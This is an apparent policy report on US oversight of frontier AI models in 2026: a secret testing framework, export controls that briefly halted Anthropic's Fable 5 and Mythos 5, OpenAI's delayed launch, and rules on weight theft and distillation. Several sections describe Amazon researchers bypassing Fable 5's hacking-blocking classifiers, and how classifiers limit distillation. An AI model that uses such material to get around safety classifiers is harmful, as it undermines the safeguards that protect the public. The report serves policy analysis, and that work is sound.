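Protect Democracy's court brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), gives more detail, citing press reports. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it, and officials from several parts of the administration would review it. The brief also mentions a restriction on access by "company employees" during this period. This detail needs confirmation, because it would be surprising if the restriction applied to all of a developer's engineers, who would have to fix whatever the testers found.

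### Demands for answers

Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, the day before the briefing. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) contains nine questions and a request for unclassified answers within 30 days. The senators asked what standards would justify restricting a model, which laws the administration would rely on, and which officials would decide. They also asked whether independent experts could help with the benchmarks and how a company could rebut a finding or file an appeal.

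The senators also asked what legal authority officials had when they told a developer, even informally, to change a model and mentioned export controls as the alternative. They argued that unpredictable decisions would push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheap and which no American official can switch off. The argument was well chosen, because the administration justifies its AI policy by the need to stay ahead of China.

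Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller developers also had a commercial complaint. A company that doesn't know the terms can't prepare for a review or judge whether to volunteer for one. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, arguing that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, and included the R Street Institute, whose Adam Thierer had attacked Biden's reporting rule.

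Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records. It sued on 1 September. It also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks. They revealed little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

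On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. It listed 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) recounts. The list is informative in itself:

- the seven-page framework
- a seven-page draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump cancelled the first signing, which discusses the legal authority for the scheme
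- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming trusted partners that could use a covered model before its release

The messages show that officials drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office, so companies apparently propose customers and the government clears them. The dates also show that officials were approving partners more than a month before the framework was finished, so the framework probably formalized an existing practice.

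The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the administration refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal, and the framework was apparently still unpublished in early December 2026. Even its supporters could not say with confidence which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with allied governments, two of the questions Conner (2026) had raised in October in *The Many Open Questions*.

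### Why voluntary, and why secret?

Trump opened the order by claiming that light regulation helps keep the United States ahead in AI, which was his main reason for making the scheme voluntary. He also promised to keep working "closely with industry". The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *New AI Executive Order* that the administration presented the order as consistent with its deregulatory approach.

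There was also a legal reason to keep the scheme voluntary. Without a new law, Trump would probably have had to use the Defense Production Act to make testing or reporting compulsory, which Republicans had condemned Biden for doing. Keeping it voluntary avoided a lawsuit and an embarrassing reversal.

The administration has said less about secrecy. In August an unnamed White House official accepted that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios, as quoted by Protect Democracy. By October the government had made a more formal case in its letter, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the records contained confidential business information and advice to the president. It also relied on a 2015 law that protects what companies tell the government about cyber threats.

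Protecting customer lists is a reasonable ground for secrecy, since a list of the banks and utilities with early access to a powerful hacking tool would be useful to thieves and competitors. The national security claim is harder to accept for the framework as a whole, because the exemption applies only to classified information and an official had described the document as unclassified. The White House had also briefed companies on it. Some passages may be sensitive, but disclosing any deadlines or appeals procedure would not help an attacker.

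### How experts judged the order

Many specialists thought the order was a useful start. Matthew Ferren, in his part of a piece written with Nguyen, described it as an attempt to create a period when defenders have the best tools and adversaries do not. He doubted that this period would last long, because other developers might soon match the tested models. Nguyen valued the early access, since otherwise only the companies that build frontier models can see what the models can do.

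The comments in Rosen and O'Brien were also favourable but proposed several additions. Joe O'Brien pointed out that companies use their most capable models internally long before releasing them, and may never release some. The 30-day period depends on a planned release, so a model that is never released could escape review entirely. Bearman wanted outside evaluators to share the work and doubted that 30 days would be enough. He wrote that evaluators who already work with developers have had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time they get.

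Others thought the order was too weak because companies could ignore it. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) approved of the structure but criticised Trump for not making it compulsory. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, asked Congress to make it compulsory, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*. The Congressional Research Service said gaps could result if major developers declined to take part or the government defined covered models too narrowly.

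A third group objected that officials had too much freedom. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argued that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses the usual rulemaking process. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gave the hypothetical example of officials secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that officials have done this, but nobody outside the process could tell if they had.

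So far the evidence supports the third objection more than the second. The 28 messages about trusted partners suggest that the leading developers have taken part, so the lack of compulsion has not yet denied the government access to the best-known models. But the secrecy already prevents customers, smaller companies and Congress from checking how officials use their influence. Refusal to take part could become the larger problem if a developer with less to lose builds a model that is very good at hacking.

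A law could deal with both objections by making review compulsory while limiting what officials may do with it. De Mooy proposed a time limit on each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. She also wanted written reasons for each decision, a right of appeal, and yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed and what the reviews found. The White House could publish those figures without waiting for Congress or revealing any tests.

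## Can the government stop a model from being released?

No American statute gives the government a general power to block the release of an AI model. But in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, ten days after Trump signed an order that kept government testing voluntary. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, and the company agreed.

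### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

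On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. "Foreign national" meant anyone who was not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, which included some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours.

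On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
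| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

The last entry in the table matters because the controls had ended by then. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners at home and abroad, although it had chosen those partners itself in April.

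### How serious was the bypass?

Both sides agree that the trouble began when another company's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later said the company was Amazon, one of its major investors and a supplier of its computing power. The two sides disagree about how much the bypass exposed.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around the model's safeguards that made a "cyber weapon" usable. According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

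Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call." When lawmakers asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

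Anthropic gave a very different account on the evening of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that if the government recalled every model with a weakness this small, no leading developer could release a new one.

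By 30 June Anthropic had examined the Amazon report more closely. It now said that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

According to Anthropic, smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic sets them to block some probably harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A bypass can therefore unlock only ordinary defensive work, which the company says is what happened in this case. A "universal" bypass would be far more serious because it would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 after thousands of hours of attempts before the launch.

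Anthropic's account is more detailed and easier to check, since others can test older models on the same flaws. But nearly all the public evidence comes from the company, which was losing business every day. Officials also reasonably worried that someone who had found one gap in the safeguards might soon find a wider one, and Anthropic's tests of one report could not rule that out. The company says the underlying model is better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws, and only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities.

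That worry is a better reason to pause Fable 5 than to pause Mythos 5. Bypassing Fable's safeguards gave nobody access to Mythos, which Anthropic had deliberately supplied with fewer safeguards and only to vetted partners. Suspending Mythos took a defensive tool away from those partners for two weeks. Lutnick may have included it because the two share a model, but he has not publicly explained why.

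### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine programming and pass them to an older model. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, their view seems at odds with Kessler's suggestion that the government's risk assessment came from CAISI.

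Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on hackers before publishing them.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research and government testing.
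- It will help to write a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Much of this extends work that the company was already doing, and none of the published commitments requires it to wait for permission before releasing a model. Lutnick described the result in grander terms, writing on X of two weeks spent ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

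A separate proposal, a scale for the severity of bypasses, may be more useful. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each bypass would be scored on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale would have given both sides a shared basis for their arguments in June. But companies have an interest in low scores, so the government would need its own testers to check them.

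### Was the Pentagon dispute the real motive?

Some critics suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

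Courts have since split over those measures. On 27 August, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that they were "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment". The judge's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) noted that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of its kind. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

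Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, made under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in its continued use of Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the three judges dissented and that Anthropic was considering its next step. Both cases concerned government contracts, so neither court decided whether the June letter was lawful or what the reasons for it were.

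Some evidence suggests that the quarrel influenced the letter. The California ruling found that senior officials had tried to make an example of Anthropic less than four months earlier. Hegseth celebrated the export controls, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have expelled the company. The government reportedly had no plans to put the same controls on other models with similar hacking ability. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, an analysis written soon after the letter, found it unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic. A critic quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials.

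Other facts suggest otherwise. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic did. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issued the letter, and Kessler said such letters need no approval from other departments. Officials lifted the controls within three weeks, after a technical repair and without making Anthropic give up either of its two restrictions. They also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute with them, to hold back its model.

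The request to OpenAI is hard to explain as revenge on Anthropic, so concern about hacking was probably a real reason for the letter. The quarrel may better explain why officials treated the two companies differently. They made their request to OpenAI before its launch, and OpenAI complied. They issued a legal order to Anthropic three days after its launch, on a Friday evening and without written reasons. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had already refused to act, that would also explain some of the difference.

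### Is using a model an export?

BIS has often sent "is informed" letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to stop sales to particular Chinese customers. Before June 2026 the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Commerce had to show that the law covered the models and that letting a foreigner use one counted as exporting it.

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules made under that act, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

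The intelligence rule is a poor match for an order that applied to all foreigners, whether or not they had ties to foreign intelligence. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner in the world. The power over emerging technology sounds broader, which may be why Lutnick cited it as well.

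It is also uncertain whether a whole AI model is legally "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not identify any such item in the letter. In January 2025, Biden's officials issued a control that covered only model weights, which Trump's officials later dropped. Weights are a much easier case because whoever receives them has the technology itself.

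Commerce had the most trouble with remote access. A customer abroad who uses Fable 5 sends a request over the internet and gets an answer. The weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and the customer never sees them or the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

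The deemed export rule, which treats releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, does not clearly help Commerce either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The essay also compares a model to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code that programmers wrote.

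Commerce could answer that customers can extract much of a model's ability by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But distillation is slow and imperfect, much like reconstructing source code from object code. The rules accept the risk of reconstruction, so Commerce would have to explain why it should treat models more strictly.

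Rozenshtein raised a more promising argument for the government. A particular answer, such as a working exploit, might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed for hacking tools that the rules already cover. That would avoid the problem of access, since the customer clearly receives the answer, but it would justify controls only on dangerous answers. To defend a ban on all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

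The order had a stronger legal basis where it covered Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. That part was also the most likely to backfire, because those employees might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

Sanctions law would probably not have worked better for Commerce. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers services more readily, since the government has used it to stop American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury office that runs sanctions has no equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

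Rozenshtein called the legal basis "facially plausible", but he was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which authorities it cited. The *Harvard Law Review* essay found the legal basis novel and uncertain. Later analyses raised serious doubts, and Commerce would have struggled to defend the ban on ordinary foreign users unless a court gave it unusual deference on national security.

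Congress also seems to have assumed that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of technology that the export rules already cover. The bill was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. It is evidence against Commerce's position but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to confirm a power an agency already has. If the bill became law, it would settle much of the argument about access, but courts might still have to decide whether a model is a controlled item.

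### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The only known court challenge to the letter came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June, saying that the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that the exemption for informational materials protected the models.

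Legion dropped the case by the end of July, after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of the company's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could switch off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Her comments appear in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

As a result, no judge decided whether the government may treat the use of a model as an export, so Commerce can make the same claim again. A short ban is also hard to challenge, because the government can lift it before a court rules. The developer has the most at stake but may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did, because a lawsuit would take longer than a repair.

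### OpenAI's limited launch

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It limited the launch at the government's request, having shown officials the model's capabilities beforehand and told them who the partners were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that officials would approve access customer by customer.

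OpenAI described the limit as a "short-term step" while the government worked out a repeatable process under the June order. On 8 July, twelve days later, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes. Officials had not yet finished the voluntary framework for such reviews.

OpenAI could legally have refused the delay, and no published document shows that anyone threatened it. But two weeks earlier, the government had taken a competitor's main product off the market. After seeing that, a company would probably have agreed to a delay of unknown length whatever officials said to it.

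Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the administration had taken over from developers in deciding which organisations could have early access to new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

### Does this amount to licensing?

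Critics on the left and right have called the result a licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it "voluntary" in name only, and argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same view on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Its main complaint was that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

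Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. He told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks, had not hired the necessary experts, and now ran an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. He was right that companies had no published standard to meet, but he exaggerated in saying that officials had done no preparatory work, because CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

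The administration denies that it has created a licensing system. Under Trump's order, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising one, and the official who spoke to CNBC made the same point. Kessler weakened this defence when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS could use the "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary route.

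In an ordinary licensing system, the law sets out who needs permission, what standard they must meet and how they can appeal. By that measure, only Anthropic has faced a formal licence requirement for access to a model, and it lasted 18 days. Other American developers can still release a model without permission. But a company has much less choice about a "voluntary" request if it expects to be punished for refusing.

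"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how the government treats the few companies with the most capable closed models, but it is less accurate for the rest of the industry. The term may also make the arrangement sound more orderly than it is, because a real licensing system would protect applicants with deadlines, written reasons and appeals. Before the export letter, Heath had argued in Just Security that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme that had no basis in statute. So far officials have avoided such a challenge in court by using a temporary order and private requests.

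Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, also objected that private letters to single companies were replacing open rules that apply to everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported similar concern among developers and their customers.

Sacks warned in May that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory, and less than a month later he publicly defended a compulsory order against Anthropic.

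It is hard to tell how often officials have intervened since July, because BIS keeps "is informed" letters confidential and a phone call leaves no public record. Anthropic released an improved version, Fable 5.1, to the public on 1 September and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Officials were still sending AI companies the names of approved partners in mid-September. VandeHei reports, without citing a source, that the NSA has sometimes slowed models down. If that is correct, some interventions never became public.

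### Could Biden have done the same?

The Biden administration is not known to have halted the release of any model, although it had the same export powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its officials used "is informed" letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. But they would have faced the same legal doubts about treating a model's use as an export, and BIS had already issued its three advisory opinions. When they wrote a control on AI models, they limited it to weights and published it as a rule.

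They also had much less reason to stop a release. When government testers got past the safeguards on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, nobody in government is known to have asked the company to withdraw it. That model was weak at hacking, so a bypass gave an attacker little help. In 2026 a much narrower bypass caused a worldwide shutdown because the model involved was far more dangerous.

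The Center for American Progress, despite its harsh criticism, accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Its view of the decision to intervene seems right, but the models' capabilities do not explain why officials gave no written reasons or why the action covered a product that only vetted defenders could use.

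### Bills that would set rules

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power in an essay published days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to rely on third-party assessments, with safeguards against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress also supports a temporary power to restrict a model, if officials must disclose when they use it, courts can review their decisions and perhaps Congress can overrule them. A law creating such a power on these terms would make the government's authority clearer than it is now and give companies a way to contest its use.

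Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

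Anthropic showed in June that it could switch off its models within hours, so a duty to be technically able to shut models down would change little for a company that runs its models on servers it controls. The power to order a shutdown would matter more, because the Commerce Department had to stretch export law to get the same result. Neither would do much about an open-weight model after its release.

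In September, senators were negotiating a broader bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws and give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). At the same time, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

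Members of both parties therefore wanted legislation but had not agreed on what it should contain. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also described Trump as still opposed to regulation, three months after his Commerce Department had taken two models off the market. According to Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026), by 16 September Congress had almost no chance left of passing a law before the midterm elections.

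Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus. In late November he was trying to get the kill switch bill passed in the short session between the elections and the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

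## How did each administration try to keep closed models and computing power from foreign adversaries?

A hostile government that wants a model like Claude Mythos Preview has four main ways to get one. Its hackers or spies can steal the weights. Its developers can copy part of the model's ability by training another model on the original's answers. They can also train their own model from scratch, either on computers they rent in a third country or on chips they buy.

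Theft is the most dangerous way for a foreign adversary to get advanced AI, because the thief gets a finished model at once and can strip out its safeguards. Both administrations nevertheless wrote far more rules about chips than about theft. Export law relies on exporters applying for a licence before they ship, so it works better for chips than for theft.

### Biden's control on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, BIS issued the first American export control on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also limited sales of advanced chips worldwide.

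BIS created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had already used for reporting. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and BIS would normally have refused one. But BIS exempted users in 18 allied countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains.

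| Destination | Advanced chips | Weights in category 4E091 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no limits | No individual licence needed |
| Most other countries | Licence or approved status needed above a yearly allowance | Licence normally refused |
| China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Tight restrictions | Licence normally refused |

A company's home country counted as well as its location, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by opening an office in London.

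BIS did not control open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. This was sensible, because guarding a closed model does little when anyone can download a better one. It also meant that the effective limit would have risen whenever someone published a stronger open-weight model.

The limits on chips applied mainly to the middle group of countries. A buyer there could import about 1,700 advanced chips a year with little paperwork. An approved operator could accumulate up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027 if it met certain security conditions. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists these conditions, which included a strict federal standard for protecting data, AI-specific cybersecurity measures, and checks on staff. Approved companies from the allied group could build in most of the world, but had to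 keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power inside that group.

BIS cited four dangers from an assessment by the Director of National Intelligence: hacking, military and intelligence uses, easier access to weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. In its opening explanation, BIS used chemical and biological weapons as its worked example. The security conditions were more relevant to hacking than this list suggests, because they would have made it harder to steal weights from a data centre abroad. Harithas (2025) noted that the framework was meant to close gaps that allowed access through the cloud and cyber theft of weights.

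Chip and AI executives objected that the rule would slow development, and European Union officials feared losing access to chips. Harithas also warned in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* that countries in the middle group might turn to open-source AI, to which China contributed the most. Malaysia, one of the countries in that group, had been on course to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026. His warning was plausible because the rule restricted many friendly countries to prevent leaks to a few hostile ones. BIS could have kept the security conditions and relaxed the limits on chip numbers.

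### When did Trump drop the rule?

Commentators give different dates for the end of the AI Diffusion Rule because the Trump administration stopped enforcing it 18 months before repealing it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it had begun rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The text stayed in the regulations, although headlines such as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) made the repeal sound complete.

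BIS confirmed this a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May. The guidance described the 2025 announcement as a decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. BIS formally repealed the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and also confirmed that BIS had never enforced the rule.

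The repeal removed category 4E091. It kept both a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of controls on chips made abroad with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Category 4E091, which covers model weights, was still in the regulations but unenforced when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Enforcing it would not have helped him much, since the weights never left Anthropic's servers. Trump's officials have not announced another control category for weights, but more general rules still apply, such as the one on foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited.

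### Protecting weights from theft

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the Biden administration that they would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against disloyal staff to protect unreleased model weights. Three months later, Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to describe their protections to the Commerce Department. In April 2024, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and allied agencies published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advised organisations to keep weights in isolated storage with very restricted access. None of these measures set a minimum security standard that officials could enforce.

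The advice was not enough to protect against the most capable attackers. In a May 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND, a policy research organisation, identified 38 ways to attack them, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. It concluded that adequate security might require developers to invest far more than they were on course to, and that they needed to start at once.

Biden's October 2024 memorandum on model testing, National Security Memorandum 25, also dealt with theft. He made foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority for intelligence collection and told agencies to give developers timely warnings about these operations.

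Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, through section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of the new memorandum is about getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers sooner. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

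That description fits the memorandum as a whole but not its provisions on theft, which go further than Biden's. In section 4(c), Trump gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. The suggested help includes:

- sharing intelligence about threats and running joint exercises in which friendly attackers test a company's defences
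- helping to vet staff
- improving the physical and digital security of data centres
- giving technical support similar to what defence contractors receive

Vetting and physical security would help against spies inside a company, whom software updates cannot stop, but a developer can decline the offer. Section 5(e) orders a set of "baseline AI security practices" for national security agencies, but these do not bind a company that keeps a powerful model on its own servers. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) presented protection against foreign theft as one of the memorandum's two main aims, but Trump, like Biden, left it voluntary for developers.

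Neither president required developers to meet a security standard at home. This is a serious gap in both presidents' policies, because one theft of a frontier model's weights could cancel the advantage gained from years of chip controls. The closest either came was the Diffusion Rule, which set conditions for approved data centres abroad.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation copies a model by training another model on its answers, so it doesn't require a break-in. The copier writes prompts about the skill it wants, such as finding flaws in code. The copy can come close to the original in the skills the prompts covered, but it is likely to be weaker in others and may lack the original's safeguards. The copier still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from.

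A filter that keeps criminals from using a model for hacking also makes the model's hacking skill harder to distil, because when the filter blocks a request for an exploit, there is no answer to copy.

Biden's officials had no rule aimed at this practice. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS told cloud companies to be suspicious if certain foreign customers used weights the companies supplied to train another very large model. That would not have covered a customer who only collected a model's answers. The proposed cloud customer rules would have revealed some large training runs, but not where the training data came from.

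In Memorandum 11, Trump listed "malicious distillation attacks" among the threats that the partnerships with AI companies should address. The memorandum defines eleven other terms but not this one, so agencies and companies have to work out how to distinguish an attack from heavy ordinary use. Sharing information could help, because a developer may see thousands of accounts sending similar questions, while an intelligence agency may know that one foreign organisation controls them.

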